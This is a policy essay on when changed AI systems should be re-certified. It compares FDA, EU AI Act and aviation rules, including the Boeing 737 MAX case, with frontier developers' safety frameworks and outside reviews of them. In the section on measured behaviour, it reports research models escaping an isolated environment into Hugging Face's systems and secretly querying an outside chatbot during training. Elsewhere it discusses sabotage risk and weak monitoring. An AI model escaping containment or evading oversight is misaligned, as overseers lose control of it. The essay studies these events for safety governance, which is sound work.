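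The request also needs evidence that the system can stay within the new allowance. A clean record adds little, so most of it has to come from tests, near misses or safeguards whose guarantees still hold. The operator should carry over any risk from harm that may not have appeared yet, and reconsider how much harm a failure could now do. If the agent has gained new powers since the first approval, the same 1% risk may be much more dangerous.

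Renewals could happen on a calendar date or after a fixed number of steps, provided that all versions and copies count against the same risk budget. Their timing should not depend on when the developer releases versions or how it names them. If use grows faster than expected, a renewal set by number of steps comes sooner, but with a calendar date the extra steps go unreviewed unless use is also limited.

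Finally, the people deciding on renewal must be able to refuse it. If a bank has dismissed every clerk who could take over from the payment agent, shutting the agent down may be so disruptive that approval becomes a formality. The operator needs to maintain an alternative throughout the first 1,000 days, before anyone knows whether renewal will be justified. The decision should also involve people who would suffer from a failure, because an operator that gets most of the benefit and little of the harm will too readily accept another 1% risk.

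## Which changes require re-certification under current rules and company policies

An operator who agrees to seek a new approval after 1,000 days also needs a rule for changes before then. Regulators and developers cannot observe a failure rate of one in a billion, so they base their rules on things they can observe: the size of a change, a departure from changes declared in advance, the system's behaviour, its capabilities, and the time since the last assessment. Each of these triggers misses some ways the failure rate can rise. A trigger may require anything from a new application, which a regulator can refuse, to an updated report that the developer writes about itself.

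### The size of the change

Many medical devices in the US reach the market because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them equivalent to a device already on sale. The manufacturer must apply again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or gives the device a major new use. The manufacturer usually judges for itself whether a change requires a new application.

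The EU's AI Act (2024) has a similar rule for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For many uses, the provider carries out the new assessment itself. If the provider believes an unplanned change affects neither compliance nor purpose, the system does not need a new assessment.

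Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The guidelines treat everything the original provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, so renaming an update doesn't end that provider's duties.

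Computation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to behaviour. The small fine-tuning runs that changed decisions in Usama and Qadir's experiments used far less than a third of the original computation, and giving an agent a new tool may involve no training at all.

A size threshold can also miss a long series of small changes. Suppose the operator in the running example updates the system every week, and each update raises the failure rate by 2%. After 1,000 days the rate is about 17 times the original, and the lifetime risk is about 5.4% instead of 1%. A rule requiring re-certification after any 10% rise would never be triggered if each version were compared with the previous week's, but it would be triggered at the fifth update if each were compared with the last certified version.

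The FDA's 2017 guidance on changes to devices says manufacturers should compare a changed device with the one in their most recent clearance, so changes too small to report individually still count towards the total change. This helps only if the manufacturer can measure the relevant change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA's *changed product rule* requires the agency to judge each design change to a certified aircraft in the context of earlier relevant changes, but it still failed to prevent two crashes. Under the rule, a manufacturer that significantly alters a certified aircraft has to meet the latest safety standards. It may keep older standards for areas the change does not affect, or where meeting the new ones would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration, or if assumptions behind its certification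 no longer hold.

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. According to a 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee, Boeing employees had discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training.

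In 2016 Boeing revised MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The revised version also worked at low speed, not just high speed, and no longer required strong g-forces before it acted. A false reading from one sensor could now set it off. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but that key certification engineers said they did not.

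In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. FAA guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion, so this assumption raised the allowed failure rate by a factor of 10,000. The assumption plays the same part as the chance that the clerk misses a wrong payment. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's tests of pilots' responses had not simulated the sensor fault, which would also have set off several other alerts at once.

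In October 2018 a false sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA told crews which procedure to follow but let the MAX keep flying. In a December risk analysis, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life. Regulators grounded the fleet after a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

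The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, recommended in 2019 that every change be evaluated for its effect on the whole aircraft. Assessors could find each part of the MAX acceptable and still miss how the stronger software, the single sensor and the pilots would interact. An operator could make the same mistake by separately testing a new payment agent and the clerk who checks its work, because the clerk's record is based on catching the old agent's errors.

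The MAX also weakens the case for relying on an initial description. The 2016 revision more than quadrupled the stabiliser movement Boeing had originally planned. Any comparison with the original design would have shown this, but a trigger only works if the people who make a change tell the people who assess it.

### Changes declared in advance

Developers who expect frequent updates can ask for approval of future changes along with the original product. Congress authorised the FDA to accept *predetermined change control plans* in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled device software in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application, as long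 as it follows the plan.

For example, a company whose software looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release an update only if it still finds at least 90% of tumours. If the company wants the software to diagnose a different disease, the company has to seek FDA review again.

The plan is much like a declared change envelope, but it limits the kinds of engineering change instead of the inputs on which decisions may change. Retraining that follows the plan can therefore alter decisions not described in the plan, and the manufacturer will notice only if its tests cover those decisions.

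Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider how one modification affects another and what all of them do together, which addresses part of the MAX problem. A fixed pass mark, such as detecting 90% of tumours, keeps small losses in performance from accumulating.

US law also prevents one form of bio-creep between products. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one must use the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes made under such a plan.

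The EU's AI Act makes a similar allowance for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as a substantial modification. The Act does not cap the number of such changes.

Anthropic has tried something comparable without a regulator. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This avoids repeating the whole argument for every minor release, but it is safe only if the scope is defined by the properties that keep the risk low. For a model that might sabotage its developer, those properties include what it can do unnoticed.

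None of these plans responds when the system stays the same and its users or attackers change.

### Measured behaviour

A trigger based on behaviour can require a reassessment even when the company hasn't updated the model. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, companies report to the EU's AI Office on the risks of their most advanced models. They have to update a model's report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include serious incidents, near misses and a material change in how people use the model. They also include further training and new tools. A company that makes such a change deliberately has to finish the reassessment before releasing it.

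The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are looser. Providers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents. An incident does not by itself require a new conformity assessment because it is not a modification, but the repair might require one.

OpenAI has twice stopped work because of what a model did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites an incident in which a research model broke out of its isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. On September 20, another research model found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot during training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes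 later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

These were visible events with limited harm, which a behaviour trigger handles best. A safeguard can fail quietly for much longer. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. After finding it, the company raised its estimate of the past risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons. No model update had caused the gap. Eleven months is about a third of the system's life in the running example.

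Small changes can also fail to set off this trigger, because detecting a 20% rise in the payment agent's errors would take longer than the agent's planned life.

### Capability reached

Many companies require stronger safeguards when a model becomes capable of something dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities triggered the Critical level for the first time.

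A fixed capability threshold has an advantage over a limit on the size of each update because twenty small improvements can reach it just as one large improvement can. It also applies whether the gain came from retraining or from better tools, provided that the developer tests the model with those tools.

The threshold's usefulness depends on the tests used to apply it. According to the blog post on Anthropic's risk report, the company's best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated, meaning that models had reached the top of the scale. A saturated test can show that an earlier model was below the threshold, but not how far a newer one is above it.

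The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, counts research as automated if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. The July version specifies that the second condition is not met if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define. That purpose is reasonable, but the same model can now be classified differently because the policy changed.

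In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Capability triggers are also poor at detecting declines in behaviour, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's lower resistance to jailbreaks. A payment agent could start sending more money to the wrong recipients without ever approaching a capability threshold.

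### Time elapsed

Re-certifying by a set deadline can catch changes that nobody noticed, including changes in users and attackers. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment risk than the current standard of assessing one model when it goes on sale. A company may use a model internally for months before any release, and several models may share the same weak safeguard.

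Under the AI Act, certificates from outside assessment bodies last at most five years for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, and at most four years for other high-risk systems. Many providers of these other systems assess themselves and receive no certificate. Even a four-year certificate would outlast the system in the running example, which has a life of 1,000 days.

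The Code of Practice requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models. But a company may skip the update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. This exception weakens the deadline when it would be most useful, which is when the world has changed around an unchanged model. A material change in how the model is used should still trigger an update under the Code's other rule, but only if the company notices the change.

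A second exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. The company has to compare scores on lightweight benchmarks and know of no difference that would foreseeably raise the risk. Equal benchmark scores are weak evidence when the failure rate is near one in a billion.

A system can also exceed its risk budget in the six months between reviews. At 10,000 steps a day, the system in the running example takes about 1.8 million steps in that time. If its failure rate rises tenfold the day after a review, it adds 1.8 percentage points to the lifetime risk before the next one, nearly twice the budget. Monthly reviews would reduce this to 0.3 percentage points but give assessors less time for each review, which is the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning a shorter interval.

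### What developers commit to when a model changes

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies usually specify when and how often evaluations take place. The trend has been away from fixed numbers. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic said had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough tests and better methods.

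The fourfold rule was useful because it counted small changes cumulatively. If each update multiplied effective compute by 1.4, the fifth would take the total past fourfold and trigger an assessment. But the rule did not cover changes in tools or users, and effective compute is only loosely related to danger.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published risk reports every three to six months rather than for every release. They cover its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, or if it discovers that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

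The first trigger can still miss gradual change. An analysis in a model's *system card*, the document that accompanies its release, is enough to add the model to those that later releases are compared against. If every release includes such an analysis and each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the trigger never applies. The next scheduled report limits this gap to about six months. The trigger also applies only when a newly released model is more capable, so an equally capable model with worse behaviour would not be covered until that report.

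Changes to safeguards face weaker requirements than changes to models. If Anthropic departs from a safeguard described in a risk report, it must track the departure and, if it is noteworthy, report it, generally in the next report. Under the policy, the company should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but it does not need outside approval before making them.

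Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment should continue, and Anthropic has to explain in its report why the benefits justify the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that the current policy abandons earlier unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. A bad reassessment result may therefore lead to a pause, but outside a few specified situations the company has not promised one.

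Google DeepMind has also moved from numerical triggers to judgement. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version commits the company to a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and to another for any later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Warning thresholds are meant to be crossed before a model reaches a critical capability level. A model that reaches such a level gets a safety review before release and, for some capabilities that could speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use. As with Anthropic's trigger, reassessment of later versions depends on improvement, so an update that only makes a model less reliable could go unassessed.

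OpenAI has added checks for cases where a model stays the same but gains access to more of the world. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

During research, the model runs in an isolated environment, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it may have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests the model's alignment and how easy its behaviour is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier programming sessions. OpenAI runs further evaluations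 before public release, and also uses outside testers for its most capable models.

These reviews would apply when a model that could only draft payments gains permission to send them, if the company treated that permission as a new stage. They do not by themselves cover a series of updates within one stage, but other commitments partly fill that gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has to revise its reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

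OpenAI wants reviews to start even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning may continue. The company regards a full safety case as an aspiration, and says that unexpected complexity at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

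### METR's review of Anthropic's assessment

Most of these policies let the developer decide whether a trigger has been met and whether the new assessment is good enough. Outside reviews of Anthropic's August report offer a check on that judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This carries confidence from one version to the next, as no-worse-than claims do in statistical safety assessment. The report also lists a limitation: capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would undermine the argument from earlier models.

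Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

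The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

The reason for the low rating matters more for future versions than the rating itself. Evidence about a safeguard outside the model may still apply after an update, but an inability argument may not, because developers update frontier models largely to make them more capable. The main support for the claim that risk is low may therefore not hold for the next version, even if Anthropic keeps its safeguards and training methods the same.

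METR's November review makes this more pressing, although it concerns automated research rather than misalignment. The outside reviewers could not rule out that an early warning threshold had been crossed without the company noticing. If a safety argument depends on limited capabilities, the developer needs to know promptly when those limits no longer hold.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's previous report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. A survey of employees was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement largely on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations, and an approval required before release cannot use such evidence.

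### Whether anyone keeps a lifetime account

None of these rules and policies includes a numerical account of lifetime risk across versions. The FDA and the EU check whether a changed product is still safe or still complies, but they do not count the risk from earlier versions against a lifetime budget.

Aviation sets numerical limits, but they apply to each failure condition per flight hour. The FAA projected 15 more MAX accidents over the fleet's whole life to decide how urgently to correct a known defect, and did not count them against any allowance. Nuclear regulators come closest to a lifetime budget because they track the cumulative effect of changes to a plant, but they compare it with a yearly frequency rather than a lifetime total.

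The companies' frameworks have no common unit for adding up risk, and Anthropic's policy contains no numerical risk budget. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the August report sets out its misalignment argument more formally than its arguments about research and weapons. The resulting ratings are still words. The misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" between February and August, which shows the direction of the change but not how much of a 1% budget the models used in that time.

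If "low" meant a risk of at most 0.1% over each six-month reporting period, a system that kept this rating for 1,000 days could have a lifetime risk of about 0.5%. If it meant at most 1%, the lifetime risk could be more than 5%, even though the "low" rating in every report would be correct.
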